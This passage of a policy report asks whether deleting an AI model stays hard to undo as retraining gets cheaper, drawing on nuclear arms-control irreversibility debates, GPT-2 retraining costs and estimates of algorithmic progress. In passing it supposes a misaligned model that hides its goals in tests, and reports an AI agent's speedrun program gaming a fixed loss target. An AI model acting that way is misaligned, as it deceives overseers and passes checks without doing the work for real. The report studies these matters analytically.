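# Does Deleting an AI Model Stay Irreversible When Retraining Gets Cheaper?

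## What deleting a model removes, and what "irreversible" means in arms control

Model deletion means erasing every copy of the file that makes an artificial intelligence (AI) system run. No treaty in force requires it, but it is an obvious candidate for an agreement to restrain advanced AI. States that judged their most capable models too dangerous would agree to erase them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles. But a state could later leave the agreement and train new models, and training a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year. A deletion that would cost a fortune to undo now might cost far less to undo in five years.

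### Weights, compute and the final training run

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input to produce an output. The weights start as random values, and a training program gradually adjusts them as it processes an enormous amount of text and other data. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists three ingredients of training: data, algorithms (the code that turns data into a useful model) and compute (the chips that do the calculating). Skilled people supply all three. A model's life has roughly three phases. Training creates the model, fine-tuning shapes its behaviour, and inference is the everyday use of the finished model. Anyone who has the finished model's weights can run inference without repeating the first two phases.

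Engineers count training compute in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 475 years to do this, so a developer would need 10,000 of them to finish in about seventeen days.

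Cost figures like these usually cover the final training run, the single full-scale run that produces the weights a developer keeps. Developers also spend money beforehand on smaller experiments, abandoned designs and a great deal of work on the data. A developer who has to retrain a deleted model does not have to repeat the experiments, because the developer already has the results.

In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work), while running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest openly available models total about one terabyte, which fits on a consumer drive.

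This is why nobody yet knows how to prove a deletion. A large training run itself creates many copies of the weights, on different machines and in snapshots saved along the way. Even with tamper-proof logs, as Barnett points out, someone could read the weights off the hardware through side channels, meaning physical traces such as power draw, and the developer who owns the machines is better placed to do this than any outside thief. A copy may also have been moved elsewhere before the inspectors came. More generally, as Harack and colleagues describe, a state can show that it has something by producing it, but to show that it lacks something it must account for every place the thing might be. Inspectors often deal with this by tracking an input that exists in a known quantity, such as chips, but there is no known quantity of files to track. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify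 International Agreements About AI Development*, see promise in security strong enough to keep weights from ever leaving a closely watched data centre, but that helps only if it is in place before the first copy gets out. A single hidden copy and a few chips would reverse the deletion at once, and the cost of retraining would then hardly matter. From here on, this report assumes that inspectors have solved this problem and that no copy survives.

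### What is left when the weights are gone

Deleting a model leaves a lot behind. The developer still has the training code, the chips for another run, and the data or at least the recipe for assembling it again. The staff remember which settings worked and which failed. Records of the model's past answers may also survive, and a developer can train a successor on them.

The staff, and everyone else, also know that such a model can be built. Until a training run succeeds, a developer can't be sure that a certain design at a certain scale will reach a certain ability. Afterward, a government deciding whether to pay for a second run can be far more confident of what it will get. Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, similarly argues in *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* (2024) that a state that once built nuclear weapons from scratch could do it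 again much more easily, because the world now knows that they work and many people understand the basics.

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), an article on how a weapons industry declines, uses a distinction from the sociology of technology between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, people stop making or using a technology but everything around it stays in place, so returning to it can be straightforward. In strong decline, the materials, the skills or the people who had them are gone, and rebuilding the technology is very hard. Deleting only a model's weights is a case of weak decline, because everything used to produce the model is still in place.

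A trained model is, however, expensive to produce. A state that dismantles its warheads but stores the nuclear material can rebuild them without paying again for the most expensive ingredient. Deleting a model is closer to destroying the enriched uranium and keeping the enrichment plant, because the state would have to pay for the whole final training run again, at whatever it costs at the time.

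### Irreversibility as a principle

Diplomats have argued for three decades about what it means for a disarmament step to be irreversible. Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2022), a background paper for a conference at the British government's meeting centre, begins its account in January 1994, when Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin committed to the "transparency and irreversibility" of nuclear reductions. One aim was to assure each side that the other was not turning surplus material back into weapons.

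Diplomats then began using the word in connection with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states forgo nuclear weapons and the five recognised nuclear powers undertake to pursue disarmament. The treaty does not mention irreversibility, but the 2000 NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* set out thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, the fifth of which applies the principle to nuclear disarmament and related arms control. In 2010 all parties recommitted to the principle, alongside verifiability and transparency.

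Norway and the United Kingdom's *Irreversibility in the context of the Treaty* (2021), a conference working paper, found no common definition of irreversibility and very few national reports with any detail on how a government applied the principle. In 2015, the United States and Russia had each described at length how they disposed of material from dismantled weapons, but neither connected this with irreversibility, though it looks like a model case.

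The most useful definition of irreversibility came from outside the negotiations. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) wrote *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* for VERTIC, a London charity that works on treaty verification, at the request of the Swiss foreign ministry. They defined irreversibility as "the costs and difficulty of reversal" because no disarmament meets the dictionary standard of being impossible to undo. A state with the raw materials, industry and knowledge can always rearm if it wants to badly enough. Their definition makes irreversibility a scale, with a state that has dismantled its warheads but kept everything else near the bottom, and one that has given up every means of making new warheads near the top. The difficulty of reversal includes the time it would take. When North Korea disabled equipment at its Yongbyon nuclear site, the measures were meant to put a restart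 about a year away, which Cliff and colleagues thought hardly counted as irreversible.

Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish removing existing weapons or materials from restricting the capacity to produce new ones. Deleting an AI model does only the first, because it leaves the capacity to make new models intact. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* takes a second distinction from an international working group, between total irreversibility, which is unattainable, and adequate irreversibility, which requires making the cost of reversal high enough. How high that cost must be will depend on how long the parties need the deletion to last.

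The definition also does not specify when to measure the cost. This matters for a deleted model because the compute needed to reach a given ability falls every year, by a factor of 3 to 60 according to the estimates Barnett collects. The same deletion can therefore rank high on the scale when an agreement is signed and low some years later, even if every party complies.

### Withdrawal, and the case for acting early

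States rarely sign arms control agreements that they cannot leave. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a study of six arms control agreements, explains that negotiators want the other side's concessions to last but also want room to respond if the world becomes more dangerous. The usual withdrawal clause lets a party leave if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, announcing its decision in December 2001, and withdrew from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations. North Korea invoked the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

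Inspectors can report that a state has begun to rearm, and the prospect of a report may deter it, but as Cliff and colleagues insist, monitoring alone cannot stop it. Once a government has decided to rearm and its public accepts the decision, the main obstacle is having to replace what it destroyed earlier.

This is the reason for the advice to take the hard-to-reverse steps first. Cliff and colleagues imagine a state that gives up all its nuclear weapons and changes its mind a year later, perhaps under new leaders. A year is probably too short to dispose of its weapons material and dismantle the plants that produce it. If the state left those tasks until after giving up its last warhead, it would still have most of what it needs to rearm, but if it had eliminated the material along the way, it would have little left to build with.

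A treaty on AI could apply this advice more easily than a nuclear treaty could. Erasing files takes hours, whereas getting rid of enriched uranium takes years, so a state could complete a deletion in the first days of an agreement, before its government had time to fall. If the weights were instead sealed in a vault under international guard, a withdrawing state could break the seal and resume within days. But acting early has a drawback here that it does not have in the imagined nuclear case, because the price of training a replacement falls after the deletion, and a withdrawing state pays the price at the time it leaves. Early deletion therefore protects well against a decision to withdraw in the first year, but much less well against one in the tenth.

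### Ford's objection

Ford thinks the whole principle is misconceived. He argues that irreversibility in the strict sense is "simply a fiction", and that demanding what nobody can deliver has no moral force. This seems right as an objection to the language of the NPT documents, and supporters of the principle largely accept it. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, grants that disarmament can never be 100 percent irreversible in technical terms, since no one can erase the knowledge. Ford's objection does not affect the 2011 definition, though. He allows that how long rearmament would take and how much it would cost are interesting questions, but complains that the word "irreversible" discourages people from asking them.

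Ford's deeper objection is that making a step hard to reverse may not be desirable. After the Cold War, the United States took thousands of warheads out of service but kept some of them intact in storage as insurance. Without that reserve, Ford argues, it would have cut its deployed arsenal more slowly and might have stopped sooner. Some advocates of abolition have gone further. Jonathan Schell proposed in 1984 that disarmed states should keep the ability to rebuild their weapons, so that each would know the others would rearm if it cheated. Ford doubts that this would work. The US National Academy of Sciences, which Cliff and colleagues quote, warned that permitted preparations would help conceal forbidden ones, and that in a crisis states poised to rearm might race to be first.

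Both sides of this dispute apply to models. A government may be more willing to delete its best system if it knows it could train another in an emergency, so cheap retraining could help get a treaty signed. But it would also shorten the race that follows if the treaty breaks down. Which effect is larger depends on how many states have the chips for a training run and how soon other states would notice one, rather than on deletion itself.

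### Deleting a system and deleting a capability

So far "the model" has referred to two things at once, and the case for deletion looks quite different depending on which of them a treaty is meant to remove.

Sometimes the aim is to eliminate one particular system. A developer might find that its newest model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and has learned to hide this in tests. The danger lies in that model's weights, so erasing them removes it. Training another model does not bring the old one back, because a new run starts from new random values and ends in a different set of weights. (A developer who had saved every random choice could try to repeat the run exactly, but small differences in arithmetic across thousands of chips usually make the results diverge.) For this purpose, verified deletion is about as close to irreversible as anything in arms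 control, and falling training costs do not change that. However, if the fault came from the data or the training method, reusing them may well produce a new system with the same fault.

Companies already take a milder step than deletion by withholding individual models. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Like a deletion, that decision applied to one model and did not commit OpenAI to giving up models of that strength.

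At other times the aim is to keep anyone from having a certain capability, whichever model provides it. Barnett's category of "catastrophically dangerous" systems is an example. It includes models that could cause catastrophic harm directly, models that could substantially help to develop such models, and models that someone could modify to do either. Because these criteria depend only on what a model can do or could be made to do, a replacement of equal ability meets them as fully as the original did, even if the two share no weights. Deleting the original therefore delays the return of the capability, for a time that depends on the cost of training a replacement.

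## GPT-2: seven years of falling retraining cost

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, has an unusually long record of retraining prices. It has about 1.5 billion weights and only continues text. OpenAI at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse but published it that November, so nobody has ever needed to retrain it. People do so anyway because the model is famous and now small enough to train on a single rented machine. The amounts they paid show what it would have cost, at several dates, to recreate GPT-2 if it had been deleted.

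### From $43,000 to $40

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimates in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026) that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He took the details of the run from a Reddit thread and a model card. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at a rental price of $8 per chip per hour. Karpathy matched the full model for $672 in 2024. On 29 January 2026, he did it in 3.04 hours with nanochat, a small open-source training program, on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Such a machine rents for about $24 an hour, so the run cost about $73.

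The cost of retraining GPT-2 fell from $43,000 to $73, or about 590-fold, which Karpathy rounds to 600. Over seven years, that is an average fall of about 2.5-fold a year (the seventh root of 590). It is also 9.2 halvings in 84 months, or one about every nine months.

nanochat keeps a public leaderboard of the time needed to match GPT-2, and the record fell by almost half in the next six weeks. The last entry that RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, lists is 1.65 hours, on 14 March 2026. At $24 an hour that is $40, more than a thousandfold below the 2019 price, and it shortens the average half-life to a little over eight months.

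| Date | Chips and time | Rental cost | Fall since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 TPU v3, 168 hours | $43,000 | – |
| 2024 | 8 H100 | $672 | 64-fold |
| 29 January 2026 | 8 H100, 3.04 hours | $73 | 590-fold |
| 4 March 2026 | 8 H100, 2.02 hours | $48 | 890-fold |
| 9 March 2026 | 8 H100, 1.80 hours | $43 | 1,000-fold |
| 14 March 2026 | 8 H100, 1.65 hours | $40 | 1,090-fold |

These are list prices. According to the nanochat project page, a two-hour run costs about $15 on spot capacity, which cloud companies sell at a discount because they can take it back at any time. Using spot capacity therefore lowers the cost by as much as a year of progress does.

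The cost also fell unevenly, by a little over twofold a year between 2019 and 2024 and by more than fourfold a year between 2024 and January 2026. Some of this acceleration may be real, but the 2024 run had to match GPT-2 on a different and narrower test. Also, few people were probably trying to make GPT-2 cheaper to train before 2024, and a contest attracts effort that the model would not otherwise get.

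The $73 does not include that effort. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated the human work behind the NanoGPT speedrun, an older contest from which nanochat takes many of its methods. It put the total at about 1,650 hours by April 2026, or about $250,000 at $150 an hour. The estimate is very rough because it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's reading of the code. Someone retraining GPT-2 today rightly leaves this sum out, because the contestants published everything. But the price fell this far only because other people kept working on the problem.

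### Fewer operations and cheaper operations

A training run gets cheaper when it needs fewer operations or when each operation costs less. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a page of notes on the record runs, the January run took 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The figure for OpenAI's run is less certain. Karpathy estimates that it processed about 100 billion tokens, counting repeats, which comes to 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP at six operations per weight per token. On these numbers, better methods and data cut the number of operations 21-fold, and cheaper operations cut the cost a further 28-fold.

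Part of that 28-fold difference comes from the chips. In 2019, $8 bought an hour on hardware rated at 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. An H100 costs about $3 an hour and is rated at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ at the precision of the January run, so a dollar buys six times as much rated speed. The rest comes from higher utilisation, the share of the rated speed that a training program achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The January run kept its H100s at about half of their rated speed, whereas the 2019 run reached about 11 percent if it processed 100 billion tokens.

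The token count is the weak point and could be wrong by a factor of three. If GPT-2 processed 300 billion tokens in training, the factor for methods and data rises from 21 to 63, the factor for utilisation drops from 4.5 to 1.5, and the chip factor stays at six.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, splits the same 600-fold fall differently. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, assigns factors of 6 to hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to optimisations and 8 to data, which multiply to 600. Optimisations here are changes that fit a program to particular chips, such as FlashAttention, which rearranges one step of the calculation so that the chip moves less data. This is largely what the utilisation factor measures. For data, he points out that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while Karpathy used FineWeb-Edu, a far more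 carefully filtered collection of educational pages.

Only the hardware factor comes from a separate measurement, a trend of 30 percent a year in operations per dollar. Byrnes guessed the other three so that all four would multiply to the right total. He offers them as a check on whether his wider views are plausible, and says he did not examine the details and has never trained a language model. His guesses are still reasonably consistent with the operation count. He attributes a factor of 40 to algorithms and data together, which matches the count if GPT-2 processed about 200 billion tokens in training. Utilisation then comes to about 2.3, close to his 2.5.

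The split matters for future costs because the factors have different limits. Byrnes notes that optimisation has a ceiling, since no program can use more than 100 percent of a chip. The January run already used half, so better utilisation can halve the cost at most once more on the same hardware. Methods and data have no such obvious limit. The best direct evidence on data comes from a later nanochat record. On 4 March 2026, Karpathy switched from FineWeb-Edu to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset, and training time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. He had already tried several other datasets without any gain.

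### What the NanoGPT speedrun measures

The NanoGPT speedrun comes closer to isolating the effect of better training methods. Contestants compete to train a model of about 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed standard in the least time on eight H100s. The chips and the text stay the same, so cheaper hardware and better data cannot explain faster times. The contest grew out of a training program that Karpathy released in 2024. Willison (2024) reported in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that the program reproduced the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes on older chips. On H100s the same job takes 45 minutes.

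By January 2025 the contestants had cut the training time to three minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record barely moved for the next half year, then fell another 20 percent by autumn. In an April 2026 note, METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors and gave the time as 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

Most of this gain of more than sixfold a year came from catching up with published research. The starting program was new in 2024 but its recipe was much the same as in 2019, and contestants set the early records by adding techniques that other researchers had published in between. METR sorted the records by where each idea came from. Imported ideas account for 6.7-fold of the gain, adapted ones for 3-fold and ideas invented for the speedrun for 1.6-fold. It therefore makes more sense to spread the 31-fold gain over the seven years since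 GPT-2, which gives about 1.6-fold a year. METR cites separate analyses by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach that put the yearly gain in FLOP efficiency at 1.6- to 1.7-fold. A cost falling at that rate would halve in about a year and a half.

Retraining cost falls faster if the reduction in training data is included. Karpathy's small model matched the original's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, after training on 10 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of what the original may have used. Including this tenfold reduction brings the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year, and shortens the half-life to about ten and a half months.

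Byrnes's factors for algorithms and data multiply to 40, while the speedrun's multiply to 300. If the speedrun's figure held for the full-sized GPT-2, a sixfold gain in chips would bring the total to 1,800-fold, three times the fall in cost that Karpathy measured. Data explains part of the gap, because it helped the larger model less, by three- or fourfold instead of tenfold. That correction brings the total close to 600 but leaves no room for gains from utilisation, which certainly improved. So some of the speedrun's methods probably do less for a model twelve times the size. This reading fits nanochat's rules, under which Karpathy accepts a change only if it works across a range of model sizes.

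The contestants show little sign of running out of ideas. METR found that a 1 percent speedup took around 16 hours of work, or $2,500, throughout the drop from three minutes to one and a half, though it doubts that the cost would stay level over a wider range. Individual gains are now small. In May 2026 a group of Yale students took the record to 81.2 seconds, and *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes dozens of failed experiments behind an improvement of 0.6 seconds.

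### What counts as matching GPT-2

These prices depend on the test used to decide whether a new model is as good as the old one. nanochat uses the CORE score, which combines results from 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-2 scores 0.2565, and a training run counts as matching it once the new model scores higher.

CORE is a noisy measure. Karpathy trained the 4 March model seven times with identical settings, and the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Three of the seven fell short of GPT-2. The average was just high enough for the record to stand, but someone who paid $48 for a single run would have had a fair chance of scoring slightly below GPT-2. The 14 March model beat GPT-2 by a wider margin, scoring 0.2626 according to a nanochat guide published by the software company Apidog.

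The score also leaves out some abilities. Educational web pages resemble the material in knowledge tests more than Reddit links do, so a model trained on them may match GPT-2's score and still be worse at, say, imitating a news story or a forum argument. Some of the eightfold gain that Byrnes credits to data may therefore come from text that suits the test. A treaty would face the same problem if the worry about a deleted model were one skill, such as finding flaws in software, because matching the model's average score could cost much more or much less than recovering that skill.

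The speedrun uses a different measure, a loss of 3.28 on text the model has not seen. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and 3.28 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens. Loss is smoother than a test score and harder to lower by picking convenient data, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. A fixed target also rewards changes that are useful only for reaching it. When METR later set AI agents to work on the speedrun, one agent's program stopped updating part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. The contest's maintainer judged this too brittle to accept.

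### Records set by AI agents

If AI systems can find better training methods by themselves, the cost of retraining could fall faster than it did when people did all the work. In an April note, METR looked for signs of this in the speedrun and found four records, all from late 2025 and early 2026, each credited jointly to an AI agent and a human. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled program was not applying one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as fairly shallow, but found them similar to a random sample of recent human ones. It is not known how much the humans steered the agents or how many failed attempts came first.

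METR then ran its own test, published in July. It gave six models up to $10,000 each in computing and model fees and had them try to improve on the speedrun's 78th record without human help. The older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no improvements that held up when re-run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, equal to one or two typical human contributions. People deliver a 1 percent gain for about $2,500, so at that budget the agents cost more than people for the same gain, although METR thinks its setup wasted a lot of computing time.

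Other results from 2026 are stronger. Karpathy's research agent, which ran five-minute experiments on a small model, produced the nanochat records of 9 and 14 March. Its changes also worked on the larger model and cut the training time from 2.02 to 1.65 hours, or 18 percent, in ten days. In June the company Recursive reported that its automated research system had cut the NanoGPT speedrun from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to slides from a conference run by AI Engineer (2026).

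In the broadest comparison, from August, the AI company Prime Intellect had 18 models work on a version of the speedrun that concerns only the optimizer, the part of the program that decides how to adjust the weights. The longest of the 153 runs took eight days on eight chips, according to the company's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that Claude Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap between the starting program and the human record, while Opus 4.8, one of the two best models in METR's test, closed 39 percent. Catching up with a published record is easier than setting one, because a model may have seen some of the ideas in its training data. Even so, the large difference between the two models suggests that the speed of past human progress is becoming a less reliable guide to the next few years.

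### Why a small model may mislead

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. nanochat's project page compares talking to its model to talking to a kindergartener, and the January run used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the previous section's example, a model with 100 billion weights. METR warns that what helps at 124 million weights may be very different from what matters above 100 billion. Karpathy had the same problem across a much smaller difference in size. Settings he had tuned on a small model did not carry over to a larger one, and he had to double the amount of text the program processes at each step.

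Some methods do carry over to large models. Muon, an optimizer that a contestant invented for the third speedrun record, was later used to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Speedrun results can also understate progress in larger models, because some of the most valuable improvements help more as models grow and have little effect in a small contest.

Experiments are also far cheaper at this size. A contestant can test an idea in minutes, and the two contestants METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. METR notes that on a leading model, it can take millions of dollars of compute to learn whether a change to the training method works. GPT-2's training has therefore been optimized more thoroughly than any large model's is likely to be, which is a reason to expect retraining costs for leading models to fall more slowly.

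The cost of training models more capable than GPT-2 has also fallen. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a model that one person trained in the evenings and finished on eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. It scored 0.384 on CORE, far above GPT-2, while an earlier nanochat model at about the same price had reached 0.310. But both models, like every run in the GPT-2 series, went through only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers of current models then train them at length to solve problems and use tools, and GPT-2's price history doesn't cover what that stage costs or how quickly it gets cheaper.

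## Models since GPT-4: how fast the compute needed to match them falls

No one tracks the cost of matching the models a treaty would cover, as people have for GPT-2. Matching GPT-4 or one of its successors takes millions of dollars of computing, so hobbyists don't repeat the run every few months, and companies rarely publish what they spend. Researchers instead use databases of models that different companies trained for their own reasons. They find later models that matched an earlier one with less training compute, and calculate a yearly rate from the difference. Published estimates of how much the required compute falls each year range from threefold to sixtyfold. After a year, a state that deleted a model would need a third of the original compute to match it at the low end of that range, and less than 2 percent at the high end.

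### Catching up and getting ahead

How long a deletion remains hard to reverse depends on the catch-up rate, the factor by which the minimum compute needed to match an existing model falls each year. If the deleted model took C operations to train and the catch-up rate is r, a state that leaves the treaty after t years needs about C/rᵗ operations to match it. The compute needed halves every 12 × ln 2/ln r months, which is 7.6 months at a threefold rate and 3.6 months at a tenfold rate.

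Most writing on "algorithmic progress" is about how fast better methods improve the best models. That is harder to measure than the catch-up rate, because it depends on what today's budget would have achieved with the methods of 2020, and nobody ran that experiment. It also doesn't tell us the catch-up rate. Copying is usually easier than leading, because rivals can pick up hints about how a company built its model and can train on the model's answers. But a company can also improve on the best models by spending more, without anyone finding a way to match last year's model with less compute.

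Both rates are for compute, measured in operations. The price of a replacement falls somewhat faster because chips also get cheaper, as they did in the case of GPT-2.

### Ho's two estimates

The most quoted figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, published by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss, a measure of error in predicting standard texts, fell about threefold a year, or by half every eight months. Their formula relates each model's loss to its size, training data and date, and treats better methods as a multiplier on size and data that grows at a constant rate. The models they used date from 2012 to 2023, before developers adopted many of their current methods.

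The margin of error is very wide. Ho's early 2026 Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. This is wider than the paper's interval because it uses updated data. The 2024 estimate also covers only pre-training, the text-prediction stage, so it leaves out the gains developers have since made by training models to reason.

Ho also concedes that modelling progress as a function of time alone wrongly assumes that every developer has equally good methods and data at any given date. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's post pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached the same score on the HellaSwag test as two families of models from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with roughly a tenth of the compute. An estimate based only on these models would suggest that methods got ten times worse in two years. Parker Whitfill has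 argued that the assumption could bias the estimated growth rate in either direction, and that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

Ho and colleagues tried again in December 2025, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. This time they measured what models can do, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number. Their method assumes that when a developer trains several models in the same way, the score rises by a fixed amount each time the compute grows tenfold:

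C = k log₁₀ F + b

Here C is the score, F is the training compute and b is the contribution of methods and data. If we know k, we can convert a rise in b into an equivalent increase in compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten times the compute adds 10 points, and that a year later a model trained with the same compute as its predecessor scores 8 points higher. The old methods would have needed 10^0.8, or about six, times the compute to reach that score. If ten times the compute added only 5 points, they would have needed about 40 times the compute for the same 8-point gain.

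The answer therefore depends on k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from only twelve models, all from three generations of Meta's Llama. Their main result was a sixfold fall a year, with intervals ranging from twofold to fiftyfold depending on the family. An ordinary regression gave twentyfold. They also looked at which later models matched earlier ones with less compute, and found a median of tenfold and a range from 2 to 400. They reported this in an appendix as a less reliable check.

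### Scher's comparison of models since 2023

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the simple comparison should have been the main method because it uses more models than the twelve Llamas. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) makes that comparison using training compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten widely used tests. Scher set a threshold at every five points on the index. For each threshold, he sorted the models that reached it by date and kept only those that used less compute than all earlier ones. A straight line fitted to the remaining models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly fall in the compute needed.

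The compute needed to score 20 points, roughly the score of the original GPT-4, fell about ninefold a year, based on eight record-holders over 28 months. The estimated yearly fall is about seventeenfold at 30 and 40 points, 210-fold at 25, and 30,000-fold at 45. Scher gave no weight to thresholds of 50 points and above, where no line had more than two record-holders. His weighted average of the slopes is 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60, and the median is 16-fold.

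The 45-point threshold accounts for most of the gap between those two figures. Without it, the same weights give about 25-fold instead of 57. Its line begins in February 2025 with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold using far less, by the available estimates. That drop does not reflect a huge improvement invented in that week. The line also covers less than seven months, and converting it to a yearly rate magnifies any chance variation at either end. The median is therefore the better summary of Scher's data.

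Scher checked the trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion weights and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that took 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and he adds 10 percent for the later stages of training, which brings the total to 8.6 × 10²⁴. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months later. It has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture of experts. Its training took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, one eleventh as much, and it beats the older model when it reasons at length before answering. If the compute needed falls 57-fold a year, an elevenfold fall takes 7.1 months, so the pair fits the trend well.

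Some of this saving in training comes from the newer model doing more computation when people use it. It wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older one, and Scher puts the bills at about $38 and $3.40. Taking the test therefore cost about eleven times as much, the same factor by which training became cheaper. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two base models (the versions that have only been through pre-training) also have similar scores. The comparison shows that a fall this fast is possible, but it may not be typical, because Scher picked two models that were both unusually efficient for their time.

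### Objections and replies

One reader of Scher's post argued that two outliers, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, drove the result, because their developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods and later models could easily match them with less. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The reader withdrew the claim but noted, fairly, that the average had changed a lot for the removal of two models.

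Scher describes a bias that is harder to remove. The method keeps whichever model seems to have used the least compute, so a model sets the trend if someone underestimates its compute, but usually drops out of the analysis if someone overestimates it. An early version found that the required compute fell 200-fold a year, until Scher discovered that the database had the wrong compute for a couple of small models.

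Newer models also have an advantage on the tests themselves, because developers train towards well-known benchmarks and test questions leak into training data. The index included tasks that require operating software tools. Hardly anyone was training models for that in 2023, so GPT-4's low score partly reflects what its developers were aiming for. Scher accepts all this but doesn't estimate the size of the effect. Ho thinks it should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

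The critic also objected that training compute stops being a good measure of cost once a model can give better answers by using more compute when it runs. Scher replied that running costs are small compared with the budget of anyone likely to do serious harm, and pointed to a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. Scher has the stronger argument on the narrow question of deletion, because a treaty tries to delay when a withdrawing state has such a model at all, and higher running costs do not delay that. They would matter to a government that wanted to run millions of copies of the model.

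After allowing for these problems, he estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 200.

### The forecast for September 2026

Scher used that estimate to make a prediction. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. He predicted that by 29 September 2026, the lowest training compute of any model to reach 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80 percent interval from a tenth of that to ten times as much. His central figure is a quarter of the compute used to train Qwen3-30B-A3B. The critic forecast 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with a narrower interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. The two had argued at length about method, but their central forecasts differed by less than a factor of two.

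The date has passed, but looking up current scores won't show who was closer, because Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in January 2026. It dropped three tests and added harder ones, and the best models' scores fell from the low seventies to about 50. A model that scores 65 today is therefore far stronger than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A fair check would require running the old index's ten tests on the small models of 2026 and estimating how much compute went into each.

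Scher had expected the index to change and was not troubled by it, because an updated index shows the cost of the work people currently care about. But a changing index doesn't help track what it takes to match a deleted model, whose abilities are fixed at deletion.

### Gains that appear only at scale

The most serious challenge to these numbers comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tried to trace Ho's threefold figure to individual inventions by training small models with and without each one. Most saved little compute, with the large exception of the Transformer, the design behind all current language models, which replaced the older LSTM from 2017 onward. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 at 10¹⁷, and by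 extrapolation about 91 at the scale of its first use.

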